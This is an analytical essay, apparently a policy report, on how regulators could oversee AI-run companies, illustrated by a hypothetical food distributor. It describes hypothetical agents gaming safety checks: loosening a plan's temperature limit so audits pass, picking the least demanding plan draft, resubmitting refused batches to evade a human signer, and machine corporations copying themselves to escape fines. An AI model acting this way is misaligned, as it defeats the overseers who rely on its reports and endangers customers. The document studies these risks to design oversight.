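California's freeway ban shows how a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. Near misses are useful because they are much more common than injuries. A clean month couldn't rule out 36 harmful orders a year. If 1 warm order in 1,000 makes a customer ill, those 36 would mean about 36,000 warm orders a year, or 100 a day. The regulator could detect them in a day by reading the thermometers.

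This works only if the near misses lead to the harm, and in a stable proportion. Warm chicken is a good indicator for many kinds of food poisoning, but listeria can grow in a refrigerator, and an undeclared nut in a sauce is dangerous at any temperature. The regulator would need separate indicators for these hazards, such as swabs from the warehouse and checks of labels against recipes, and it would have no indicator for a disaster that nobody has imagined.

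The agents can game a count of near misses. If the regulator punishes every warm order, they have a reason to make the thermometers read low. The regulator could reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more severely than the near miss itself. A company that reports more near misses may also just be better at looking for them.

It is also hard to know how many near misses justify a ban. California acted after repeated near misses, when earlier corrective measures had failed to keep the cars out of construction zones. But a freeway ban moves some passengers to human drivers, and without a comparison of human and automated crashes on freeways, nobody can tell whether those passengers are safer.

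### Paying for harm instead of passing a test

A law could drop the test and make the company pay for the harm it causes. The truck makers could argue that their engines had met the standard, but a distributor that had to compensate everyone it made ill could not defend itself by showing that it had passed an inspection. The agents could also game only the finding that the company was responsible.

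That finding is hard to make for many kinds of harm. Nobody can trace a particular death to a particular truck's exhaust, and the 4,100 deaths in the diesel case are a statistical estimate. Even the settlement's full cost of more than $1 billion comes to only about $250,000 per death. Illness from contaminated food is easier to trace, because laboratories can match bacteria from a patient to bacteria from a warehouse, as long as somebody takes samples from both. The regulator could help by requiring the distributor to keep a sample from every batch and by storing the delivery records where the agents can't edit them.

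Liability also works poorly for rare disasters that a clean record can't rule out, because the company may give the risk too little weight beforehand or go bankrupt afterwards. An insurer would have to price that risk in advance from the same short record the regulator has, so it might demand to see how the company controls its risks.

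## Does it work to make firms plan for their own risks?

Management-based regulation requires a company to explain how it controls its risks, which an insurer can also ask it to do. Since the 1990s, American governments have required food plants, chemical plants and factories that use toxic substances to plan for their own risks, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### How a food plant makes its plan

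For most of the twentieth century, US meat inspectors judged carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that can detect rotten meat but not bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) told meat and poultry plants to adopt a planning system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for seafood and juice. The table follows the steps that Coglianese and Lazer describe, using chilled chicken at the food distributor as the example.

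| Step | What the distributor might write |
|---|---|
| Draw a flow chart and list what could go wrong at each stage | Bacteria could multiply if the chicken gets warm |
| Find the critical control points, where the firm can remove a hazard or make it acceptably small | The cold store and the truck |
| Set a limit for each point | 5°C or colder |
| Decide how to check the limit, and how often | A probe takes a reading every five minutes |
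| Decide what to do after a breach | Hold the chicken, find and fix the cause, and sell nothing unsafe |
| Test whether the whole plan works | A laboratory checks some delivered boxes every week |
| Keep records of all this | Temperatures, breaches and repairs |

The firm writes its own plan. Regulators publish guides with sample hazards and controls, but a plant can use others if it can show that they work. Inspectors may read the plan and the records, and take their own samples. American plants can start without having their plans approved, while Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance.

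The other rows in the table depend on the first. If nobody lists a hazard, the plan has no control point, limit or records for it, so a plant can follow its plan perfectly and still make people ill.

### Plans for toxic chemicals and accidents

Massachusetts requires less of factories that use large quantities of toxic chemicals. Under its Toxics Use Reduction Act, a factory must trace each chemical through the plant, look for ways to use less, and have a state-authorized planner certify the plan. The factory doesn't have to carry out the plan, and the public can't read it. The law relies on the factory's self-interest, since wasting less solvent means buying less. In one survey, about 80 percent of the factories said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans.

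Self-interest is a weaker motive for preventing rare disasters. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. OSHA responded in 1992 with a rule on "process safety management", which covers more than 25,000 American facilities, from drug factories to sewage works. A firm must analyze what could go wrong in each process that uses a listed chemical, and rank the processes by factors such as how many workers an accident could affect. It must write operating procedures and certify them every year. Unlike a Massachusetts factory, it must also carry out its plan, and it must audit its compliance every three years.

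Planning rules vary in how specific they are. The Environmental Protection Agency's companion rule to protect the neighbors lists eight subjects that the operating instructions must address, including emergency shutdowns and how to restart afterwards. Massachusetts regulations require only a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways to reduce toxics. Inspectors will struggle to enforce a phrase like that consistently, but a rule that spells out everything removes the flexibility that was the reason for letting firms plan.

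### Did the plans reduce harm?

The best evidence comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. Fourteen states adopted planning laws in the 1990s, and *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 factories across states and over time. Factories under planning laws reduced their toxic releases by more pounds than other factories did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) reports an early finding from this research that the reduction was nearly 60,000 pounds larger than at comparable factories without such a law.

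Following the same factories over time removes the effect of lasting differences between them, such as their industry. It works less well for separating the effect of a planning law from the effects of anything else the state did in the same years. The Massachusetts figures show why a comparison is necessary. The state credited its law with at least part of an 87 percent fall in toxic releases from 1990 to 1999, but many New England states did better than the national average without a comparable program.

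The release data also come from the factories' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* finds that helping regulators monitor polluters could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators could verify the reports. A rise might mean only that factories were reporting more honestly.

The benefits may not last. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese warns that firms may take planning seriously at first and later let it become rote paperwork. Under a law like the one in Massachusetts, the effect might also fade because a factory will probably find the easiest savings when it writes its first plan.

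For food, Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used data from 1998 to 2008 to compare the change in illnesses linked to juice with the change in a group that the rule didn't affect. They estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year. But the rule also sets a performance standard, under which processors must cut the most resistant dangerous microbe in their juice to one hundred-thousandth of its starting level, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from planning.

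The results for meat are more impressive but less reliable. After HACCP began, Salmonella became 10 to 60 percent less common in meat, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Neither figure is based on a comparison group, and the USDA introduced limits on Salmonella at the same time as HACCP.

The evidence on chemical accidents is the weakest. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but half of that period had passed before OSHA issued its rule in 1992, and the companion rule followed only in 1996. Planning rules seem most necessary for rare accidents, where it is also hardest to show that they work.

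### Plans that stayed on paper

Many food plants did not complete a hazard analysis, the first row of the table. When the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, 44 had significant violations and 42 had an incomplete hazard analysis. These were less than 1 percent of the plants it inspected and may not have been typical. But three years after the FDA's rule for fish processors took effect, most of them also had plans that violated it.

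The USDA had inspectors in every plant who knew how to check whether a plant was following its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans. A plant that improved its plan might wait years for someone to look at the new one. The FDA visited fish processors only once a year and examined a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

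Firms also had a reason to leave out any danger that was expensive to fix and that an inspector was unlikely to notice.

The fall in Salmonella suggests that even bad plans may have improved practice, though the new limits on Salmonella could also explain it.

### What made the difference

Coglianese and Nash draw on several other studies to explain why some plans changed what firms did. Most of the programs in these studies were voluntary or required by customers rather than the government. In a survey of 3,200 factories, those that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer insisted reported more progress than other factories on energy use, recycling and spills, but not on anything else. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal program and reported cleaner operations, but many of the improvements had come before the program began. Boston's Charles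 River became much cleaner after the Environmental Protection Agency set a goal for it, and the researchers credited much of this to the inspections and enforcement that followed.

Plans therefore seem to work best when they reveal something the firm wants to do anyway, or when an inspector is likely to check. Coglianese and Nash summarize a discussion among experts, many of whom doubted that planning alone would lead firms to make large investments. They also thought that small firms often lack the staff to plan well.

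Managers' attitudes also matter. A study of pulp and paper mills in four countries sorted the mills by management style, from "true believers", who looked for improvements that no law required, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their legal duties. The true believers' mills polluted less. Regulators who require managers to write a plan cannot also require them to care about it.

The tests by Hong and colleagues showed that instructions are a weak form of control, so changing the priorities of an AI-run company may be harder than it seems. The food distributor's owner can add "prevent food poisoning" to the managing agent's targets in a minute, and a regulator can check that it is there, but the new target would conflict with existing ones for sales and waste. A regulator would learn more by checking what the agents do when the targets conflict, for example whether they throw away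 $40,000 worth of chicken after a power cut.

### The argument for a leash

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation for AI because AI systems vary so much. One recommends films and another looks for skin cancer. Systems built for the same job can differ in their design and training data, and developers keep changing them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have cataloged more than 1,000 risks from AI. A regulator can't specify a safe design for all of these systems, and often can't measure the result either. Under voluntary standards, AI should be "fair" or "safe", but according to the essay in The Regulatory Review, the standards don't define either term in a way that anyone could test.

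Under their proposal, a firm would document what its AI is for, how it could fail and whom it could harm. It would test the system, including by trying to make it misbehave, and keep looking for new problems after release. The requirements would be stricter for more dangerous uses and for systems with a bad record, which might need a regulator's approval. Coglianese and Crum suggest deciding whether to regulate at all by asking whether a person doing the same task would be regulated, a test the food distributor clearly meets.

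The argument from variety is strong for AI in general but weaker for one industry. A food regulator doesn't have to write rules for cancer scans, and can still set fixed rules for known dangers such as warm chicken and undeclared nuts. But the ways agents might cause these harms vary, because the distributor can change its models and instructions at any time. The case for requiring the distributor to plan for its own risks is therefore much stronger for its agents than for its refrigerators. Coglianese and Crum accept such a mixture, and say that regulators can add fixed rules where the right answer is obvious.

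Their argument also depends on a vigilant person supervising the AI. In one of their examples, a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018 detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her, but could not classify her. The human driver, whose job was to take over, was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. That may be right, but staying vigilant would probably be harder for the distributor's owner, who has 400 agents to watch instead of one car.

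### When nobody knows enough to plan

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* why even an attentive owner might fail. These legal researchers at Queen Mary University of London studied British rules on online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU's AI Act. All of these rely on firms to identify risks, introduce safeguards, monitor the results and make corrections. That requires knowledge of the risks and control over them, and with AI agents a firm may have neither, because the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means.

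Other firms often have the missing knowledge. The developer of the distributor's model might know that it misreads some date formats, but not that anyone uses it to track chicken. The firm that turned the model into a warehouse agent knows about warehouses, and the owner knows about the customers. Business secrecy discourages all three from sharing what they know. Some risks appear only when the parts work together, so no supplier could have warned the owner about them.

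Reed and colleagues also argue that firms may prefer not to know about their own problems. Careful monitoring creates evidence that a company knew of a problem and a duty to act on it, whereas a company that hardly looks can plead ignorance. If a bank's compulsory monitoring reveals biased lending, for example, the finding could count against it under financial, data protection and AI rules at once.

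Reed and colleagues base this part of the argument on legal reasoning and don't measure how often firms avoid looking for their own risks. But they cite a review by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found that many online services left important governance information out of their risk assessments. The services may have done this deliberately, or they may have been new to the task. Still, the argument is consistent with Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which a firm avoids planning if it might have to pay for what it finds.

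Regulators can reduce this problem. American agencies have tried to assure firms that they will generally not use internal environmental audits against them, and Britain's data protection regulator takes it into account when a firm reports its own breach. A law could also make it an offense to run agents without keeping full records of their actions, so that a company without records could not escape liability by pleading ignorance.

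The lack of knowledge is harder to fix. Reed and colleagues think firms should set technical limits on what an agent can decide, because reviewing its decisions is not enough. Such limits reduce how much the owner has to know. If the agents can't change a product's use-by date, nobody has to predict why they might. Reed and colleagues also want suppliers to share more information. British financial rules already require firms to make sure outsourcing suppliers disclose problems and give the regulator access. A big bank can get such terms from a software company, but a food distributor with one owner probably can't, so the regulator would have to impose the duty on the supplier directly.

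Reed and colleagues conclude that management-based regulation is still appropriate if regulators adapt it. They disagree with Coglianese and Crum mainly about who should monitor the AI agents. Reed and colleagues expect the monitoring to happen while the agents work, and almost certainly to require other AI systems.

### When AI writes the plan, follows it and audits it

AI makes planning much cheaper, which removes one reason firms don't do it. Consultants might charge the food distributor $150,000 for a hazard analysis that its own agents could do for $500. But firms still have a reason to avoid bad news, since even a free analysis could reveal a precaution that the regulator would force them to pay for.

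Cheap planning also gives the company a new way to cheat. It can run the analysis 20 times and submit the version that asks for the least. If each run has an independent 80 percent chance of mentioning an expensive hazard, the chance that at least one leaves it out is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

An agent told to produce an acceptable plan at the lowest cost might do this even if no one asked it to hide a hazard. The regulator could require the company to keep every draft, or could run the analysis itself.

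A plan can also fail when the company writes it honestly. Suppose one model runs the agent that writes the distributor's plan, the agents that carry it out and the agent that audits it. The plan lists nut allergies as a hazard and requires a label check for every new product. A supplier then replaces the pine nuts in its pesto with cashews but keeps the same product code. The agents don't treat the pesto as new, so they don't check the label, and restaurants serve cashews to people allergic to them. The auditing agent compares the records with the plan and correctly reports that the company did every check the plan required.

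The owner could also ask the auditing agent to look for gaps in the plan. But that agent runs on the same model that assumed products with the same code have the same recipe, so it may well make that assumption again.

The agents could also change the plan to fit the company's behavior. If the cold store keeps reaching 6°C, the agents should repair it. An agent with permission to revise the plan could instead find a study that supports a limit of 7°C and raise the limit, and the next audit would show full compliance. A human manager could do the same, but would probably have to persuade a colleague or sign the change. The regulator can't ban revisions, because the firm must keep its plan up to date. The regulator could let agents tighten a limit on their own, but require a qualified person from outside the company to approve any change that loosens one.

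### Who could check the plan?

One repair is to have a model from another developer do the audit. It should write its own list of hazards before it sees the plan, so that the plan doesn't steer it. Comparing the lists also gives a rough idea of what both models missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of hazards on the two lists, m is the number that appear on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose the planning model lists 40 hazards and the auditing model lists 36, with 30 in common. The estimated total is 48, and the models together found 46, so they seem to have missed only two.

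That estimate assumes that the models miss things independently. Models tend to share errors even when different companies build them, so the true number is probably higher. A person can help show how much higher. Suppose an experienced food inspector lists 25 hazards, and the models' list of 46 includes only 20 of them, or 80 percent. If the models found the same share of all hazards, the total is about 58, and they missed about 12 instead of two. These figures are invented. The inspector will miss some hazards too, but not necessarily the same ones.

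This is a much better use of a person's time than reading a sample of the 200,000 daily decisions, since a list of 50 hazards fits on a few pages. The inspector could also follow one product from the supplier to the restaurant and compare the label with the catalog at each step, which would probably reveal the cashews. The owner, whose background is in sales, would be less likely to know what to look for.

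The company could hire an outside auditor to do this. Coglianese and Lazer see advantages in private auditors, who can specialize in one kind of business and stretch a regulator's small budget. If audits are voluntary, the regulator can also give more attention to the firms that refuse them. But auditors want to keep their clients, as New Zealand's building certifiers did, and will probably be a little more lenient than a government inspector. The Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with using auditors, including insurers' safety engineers. That may help, because an insurer that overlooks a danger could have to pay for the accident. The regulator should also ask which model the auditor uses, because an audit adds little independent checking if the model that wrote the distributor's plan also reviews its records.

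### Assessors inside AI companies

AI developers have begun to let outside experts work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Under agreements from November 2026, OpenAI's four outside assessors can work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

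Unlike the USDA's meat inspectors, the assessors have the expertise to tell a good plan from a bad one. They can also disagree with the company in public. METR said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in assessing the speed-up, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the best evidence for METR's conclusion. The assessors are also there because the companies agreed to it, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers.

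The food distributor would benefit only indirectly. An assessor at the company that built its model might discover that the model tends to treat products with the same code as identical, which the distributor's owner needs to know. If the developer removed that finding from the report as confidential, the owner would not see it. A regulator could require developers to tell their business customers about such weaknesses, even when they keep the technical details secret.

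There are also too few experts to put six in every warehouse. An ordinary auditor might visit the distributor twice a year and send the owner a list of problems. The owner would have to decide which problems mattered and whether the repairs had worked, probably by asking the managing agent.

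## Must a human be in control and answerable?

The owner of the food distributor can shut the company down at any time, but relies on the managing agent to know whether there is a reason to. Many writers on AI want the law to require that a human control such a company and that someone answer for what it does. On paper the owner already fills both roles, so the requirement means little without a more precise definition of control.

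### What control means

The best-known definition comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Campaigners proposed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, and the idea won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition that engineers could design for.

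They argued that a person doesn't control a system just by being "in the loop". That person might be able to change only the parts that matter least, or might know so little that the job amounts to pressing a button when a light comes on. Even someone whose choices make a real difference isn't in control if they misjudge what the system can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions instead. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that investigators can always trace what the system did to at least one person who helped design or operate it. Putting someone's name on a form doesn't meet this condition. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to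 decision-support software, quotes a fuller wording in which the system's actions must be traceable to someone's "proper moral understanding".

Both conditions adapt a theory by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people can be responsible for their actions, even though those actions have causes, as long as they act in a way that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that handing a decision to a machine doesn't automatically end human responsibility for it, and that even a highly autonomous system could remain under human control.

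Scholars of autonomous weapons disagree about when a human must exercise control. Some think careful planning before an attack is enough, while others want an operator to decide shortly before each one. The distributor's agents make 200,000 decisions a day, so its owner could control most of them only by setting goals and limits in advance.

### Testing the food distributor

A regulator could test tracking by changing a fact that should matter and watching what the agents do. If the agents learn that a customer is a nursing home, whose residents are especially vulnerable to listeria, they should take more care over its smoked salmon. If a truck's refrigerator fails, they should call the truck back even if no rule mentions refrigerators. Agents fail the condition if they carry on as before because their targets cover only sales and waste.

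Deciding whose reasons count is harder. The owner has a good business reason to throw away less food, and the agents might respond to it perfectly while ignoring the customers' interest in not getting sick. So in a regulated company, some of the reasons the agents respond to have to come from the law.

The distributor would probably fail the tracing condition. Suppose the cold-store agent's new defrosting schedule lets bacteria grow. The owner set the agent's targets but doesn't understand bacteria, and the engineers who built the model have never heard of the schedule. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that machine learning can't begin until a person has set a goal, so every AI output follows from a chain of choices by identifiable people. That is true of the defrosting schedule, but it shows only that people helped cause the harm, not that any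 of them understood it.

The difference matters in court. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some kinds of civil liability require little more than causing the harm, while criminal guilt usually also requires knowledge, intention, and the capacity and opportunity to act differently. A court might therefore order the distributor to compensate its customers but have nobody it could fairly convict.

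A company can achieve the required results and still fail the tracing condition. Suppose the distributor makes fewer than one customer in a million ill, year after year, and no person knows why its methods work. It would satisfy a performance-based rule on illness. But nobody could judge whether its results would stay as good after a change of model, or explain to a customer who did get sick what had happened.

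A company can also fail the tracking condition when a person signs off on everything. Suppose the distributor hires a microbiologist to sign every release of chilled food. She understands the risks and accepts that she will answer for them, so an investigator could trace a bad delivery to her. But the agents pursue their waste target regardless of her judgment. During a heat wave she asks for shorter routes, and her request goes into a comment box that no agent reads. If she refuses to sign for some chicken, the agents resubmit it an hour later under a new batch number.

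### Why insist on a person?

Organizations have already tried to blame their software. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, and its efforts to recover money from them caused serious long-term damage. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority argued that it had not discriminated, because no human had decided to. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this and held that anyone who uses such a system is responsible for acting on its output. Blycha and colleagues cite a similar 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

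California has written the same principle into law. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*).

These rulings and laws make the organization responsible without making any person in it answerable. A company can pay a fine without anyone having to explain what went wrong or personally losing anything.

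A person with authority can also correct mistakes that nobody foresaw. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that every workable institution needs identifiable people with defined authority to act, and that companies, investors and governments are giving up control of AI in a way that leaves nobody able to refuse. At the distributor, illness figures might reveal a problem, but somebody would still have to decide to stop the trucks, and an agent with a sales target might be the wrong one to make that decision.

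Legitimacy is a separate concern, because some people object to machines making certain decisions however well they make them. The objection is strongest for weapons. The Holy See, for example, considers it wrong in principle to give a machine control over life and death. The objection is very weak for delivery routes, but it has some force when an agent fires a driver or cuts off a restaurant's credit, since the person affected may want to argue with someone who can understand their situation and change the decision. A legislature could require human control over firing and credit decisions without requiring it over delivery routes.

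### Overseers who only sign

The main argument against requiring a human overseer is that the overseer often adds nothing. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that operators have limited information and little time, and tend to accept whatever an automated system proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues that involving a person guarantees nothing when the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities.

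In 2023, for example, the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims in which the test didn't match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures. But nobody can exercise medical judgment in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures can't have been much of a safeguard.

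Experts also defer to software when they have time to think. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but wrong suggestions still cut their accuracy from 82 percent to about 46 percent.

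Human involvement can make a good system worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding people tended to lower performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination tended to beat both when the people were better.

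These experiments used much weaker AI than today's, so a person probably now makes the result worse in more tasks. But the experiments mostly measured accuracy on ordinary cases, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters or an AI that hides what it is doing, which are two of the best reasons to keep a person involved.

If 1 percent of the distributor's decisions needed the microbiologist's approval, she would have about 14 seconds for each. The regulator could test her as it would an AI reviewer, by planting mistakes among the genuine requests. If she approved 40 of 50 planted mistakes, the regulator would know that her approval gave little protection. It could then require the company to send her far fewer decisions, instead of punishing her for failing at an impossible job.

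### When the fine is bigger than the company

A regulator that gives up on human overseers and judges the company by its results has to rely on penalties. Suppose the distributor could earn an extra $2 million by skipping safety checks, and the regulator would catch it one time in ten. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the regulator catches the breach, F is the fine and G is what the company gains from it. With p at 0.1 and G at $2 million, the fine has to exceed $20 million.

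But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose the distributor has paid the $2 million to its owner and has $1 million in assets when the regulator arrives. However large the fine, the company will lose at most $1 million, so its expected penalty is at most $100,000, or a twentieth of the gain. Better enforcement alone can't solve this, because even if the regulator caught every breach, the company and its owner would together still gain $1 million.

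Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, the title of a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. Human-run companies have it too, but an AI-run company may need very few assets, since it can rent its models and hire contractors who own the trucks. A human manager may also fear prison or losing a career, regardless of how much money the company has.

One remedy is to make the company hold enough capital to pay the fine. The amount depends on how often the regulator catches breaches.

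| Chance of catching a $2 million breach | Capital needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | More than $20 million |
| 25 percent | More than $8 million |
| 50 percent | More than $4 million |
| 100 percent | More than $2 million |

The distributor could therefore manage with much less capital if it kept records that its agents couldn't alter and the regulator could search. The regulator would also have to stop the company from paying the capital out to its owner. Delaware's draft bill on AI-run companies includes a capital rule, but a single minimum for every company would be too low for some and would prevent harmless small ones from operating.

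Compulsory insurance would help victims more reliably than it would deter the company, because the insurer pays. It deters only if the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones, since otherwise it would charge both the same. An insurer that knew the distributor was skipping checks would charge at least $2 million to cover a one-in-ten chance of a $20 million claim, which would cancel the gain from skipping them. Insurers may also be unable to cover fines, since many legal systems forbid it.

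Blycha and colleagues raise a related problem with strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm even if it was careful. If companies have no practical way to manage or insure that risk, they may avoid using agents altogether.

Lawmakers could also let the regulator collect from the owner, who received the $2 million. This would override limited liability, which normally protects investors from losing more than they put in, so a law might apply it only to owners who control the company or have taken money out of it. Collecting from the owner would not always be enough. If the owner has $3 million, the total at risk is $4 million and the expected penalty is still only $400,000. But a court can also imprison an owner or ban them from running another company.

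### Companies that copy themselves

In *The Rights Monster* (December 2, 2026), Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre warn about "machine corporations", companies that AI runs alone, without a human who is in control and answerable. Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI.

In their main scenario, as Markovic describes it, thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves its assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. Each company breaks the law whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while the people who run competing companies also risk prison.

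Copying makes the deterrence problem worse. If the distributor's agents split its $1 million among 20 companies, each would risk only $50,000 and face an expected penalty of $5,000 for a breach. The regulator could make companies under common control pay one another's fines, but it would first have to prove that the same agents controlled them.

Prosecutors would also struggle to prove intent. In a human-run company, they can question employees and read their emails. In a machine corporation, they would have to look for intent in the agents' reasoning logs, which could run to millions or billions of documents. METR's investigators already needed AI to get through about 1,300 transcripts, and Hoel and Aguirre fear that future models will reason in forms that people can't read at all.

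They also object to machine corporations on political grounds. Companies have gradually acquired many of the rights of people, including the right to spend money on elections. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) argues that an AI running a company would in effect inherit these rights. At least four US states have laws against AI personhood, but those laws wouldn't prevent this because the company is the legal person.

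Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have a known person who really controls it and has to answer for its actions. They would also register each agent under an ID like a license plate, tie it to a human supervisor, and ban reasoning that people can't read. International rules against money laundering could deny access to the banking system for companies that refused to comply.

They describe a scenario, not a real case, and human criminals already use shell companies in much the same way. They also admit that they don't know how to stop people from accepting money to pose as the accountable human. The tracking condition suggests a partial answer. The regulator could tell the supposed controller to change something that would cost the company money, such as its delivery area, and see whether the agents obeyed. A paid stand-in with no authority would fail this test, but one whom the agents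 obeyed only during inspections might pass.

### Giving AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to give more rights to future AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have their own goals. They argue that laws designed to hold humans accountable will fail once AI can operate without human oversight, and that threatening the AI itself with legal penalties won't help much. Its developer already has good reason to switch it off or reprogram it if its goals differ from the company's, so an AI that expects this has little more to fear from the law.

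They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay peaceful** | 5 each | Humans 0, AI 8 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 8, AI 0 | 2 each |

Without trade, attacking earns 8 instead of 5 against a peaceful opponent, and 2 instead of 0 against an attacker, so both sides attack and get 2. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. If years of trade added 10 to each side's payoff from peace, attacking a peaceful partner would earn 8 instead of 15. Peace would then be stable but not guaranteed, because with these numbers each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are not a complete solution.

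They consider such rights a prerequisite for putting legal duties on AI directly. That makes sense for fines at least, since a court can't take property from an AI that owns none. Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026) presents law professor Wulf Kaal's version of the idea, in which the risk of losing a good reputation might discourage an agent from misconduct and give it a reason to accept a temporary shutdown. Neither property nor reputation would deter an agent that could easily start again under a new name.

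Another proposal, the "A-corp", falls between these positions. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes a company that humans would own and AI would run, and that would be legally required to disclose its ultimate owners. A regulator could then find the owners, but they wouldn't have to control anything. The AI agents would have a reason to protect the company because they would get computing power through it, which they need whatever their goals.

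Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, worry less about AI-run corporations than about hypothetical AI systems with the same fundamental rights as humans. In their view, the state already has an off-switch for corporations, because governments create them and can dissolve them, but it could not simply revoke fundamental rights.

Their argument is persuasive as a matter of law, but dissolving the food distributor would end only its legal existence. Its agents would still be running on rented computers and could be working for a new company the same day. To stop them, the regulator would also need the power to give orders to the suppliers of the models and computers. Dissolution is also a weak threat, because a copy of the company could earn the profits that the original lost.

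### Personal liability in British finance

Britain already makes individuals answerable for the conduct of financial firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Regulators must approve senior managers, each of whom has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager in charge of that area, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

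The regime can penalize managers who relied on somebody else's technology. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and failures locked many customers out. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to ensure that TSB properly supervised the system's supplier. He had accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. Under a similar law, the distributor's owner could be penalized for accepting the managing agent's daily summary.

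Approving managers in advance also makes it harder to use stand-ins, because the regulator can reject someone who doesn't understand the job. But a bank can divide responsibility among a dozen well-paid specialists, while the distributor has one owner with a background in sales.

It is also unclear what steps are reasonable for someone in charge of 400 agents. According to Reed and colleagues, a 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, recognized that managers who delegate to agents may be unable to exercise meaningful human control. The review left it to future reforms to settle whether firms could use that lack of control as a defense.

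Blycha and colleagues doubt that unpredictability is a good excuse. Courts generally ask whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Agents have exceeded their instructions in enough published incidents that a director should expect it. On this view, reasonable steps would include limiting what the agents can do and keeping a way to withdraw their authority, both of which the owner could do without understanding bacteria.

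### How strict duties soften

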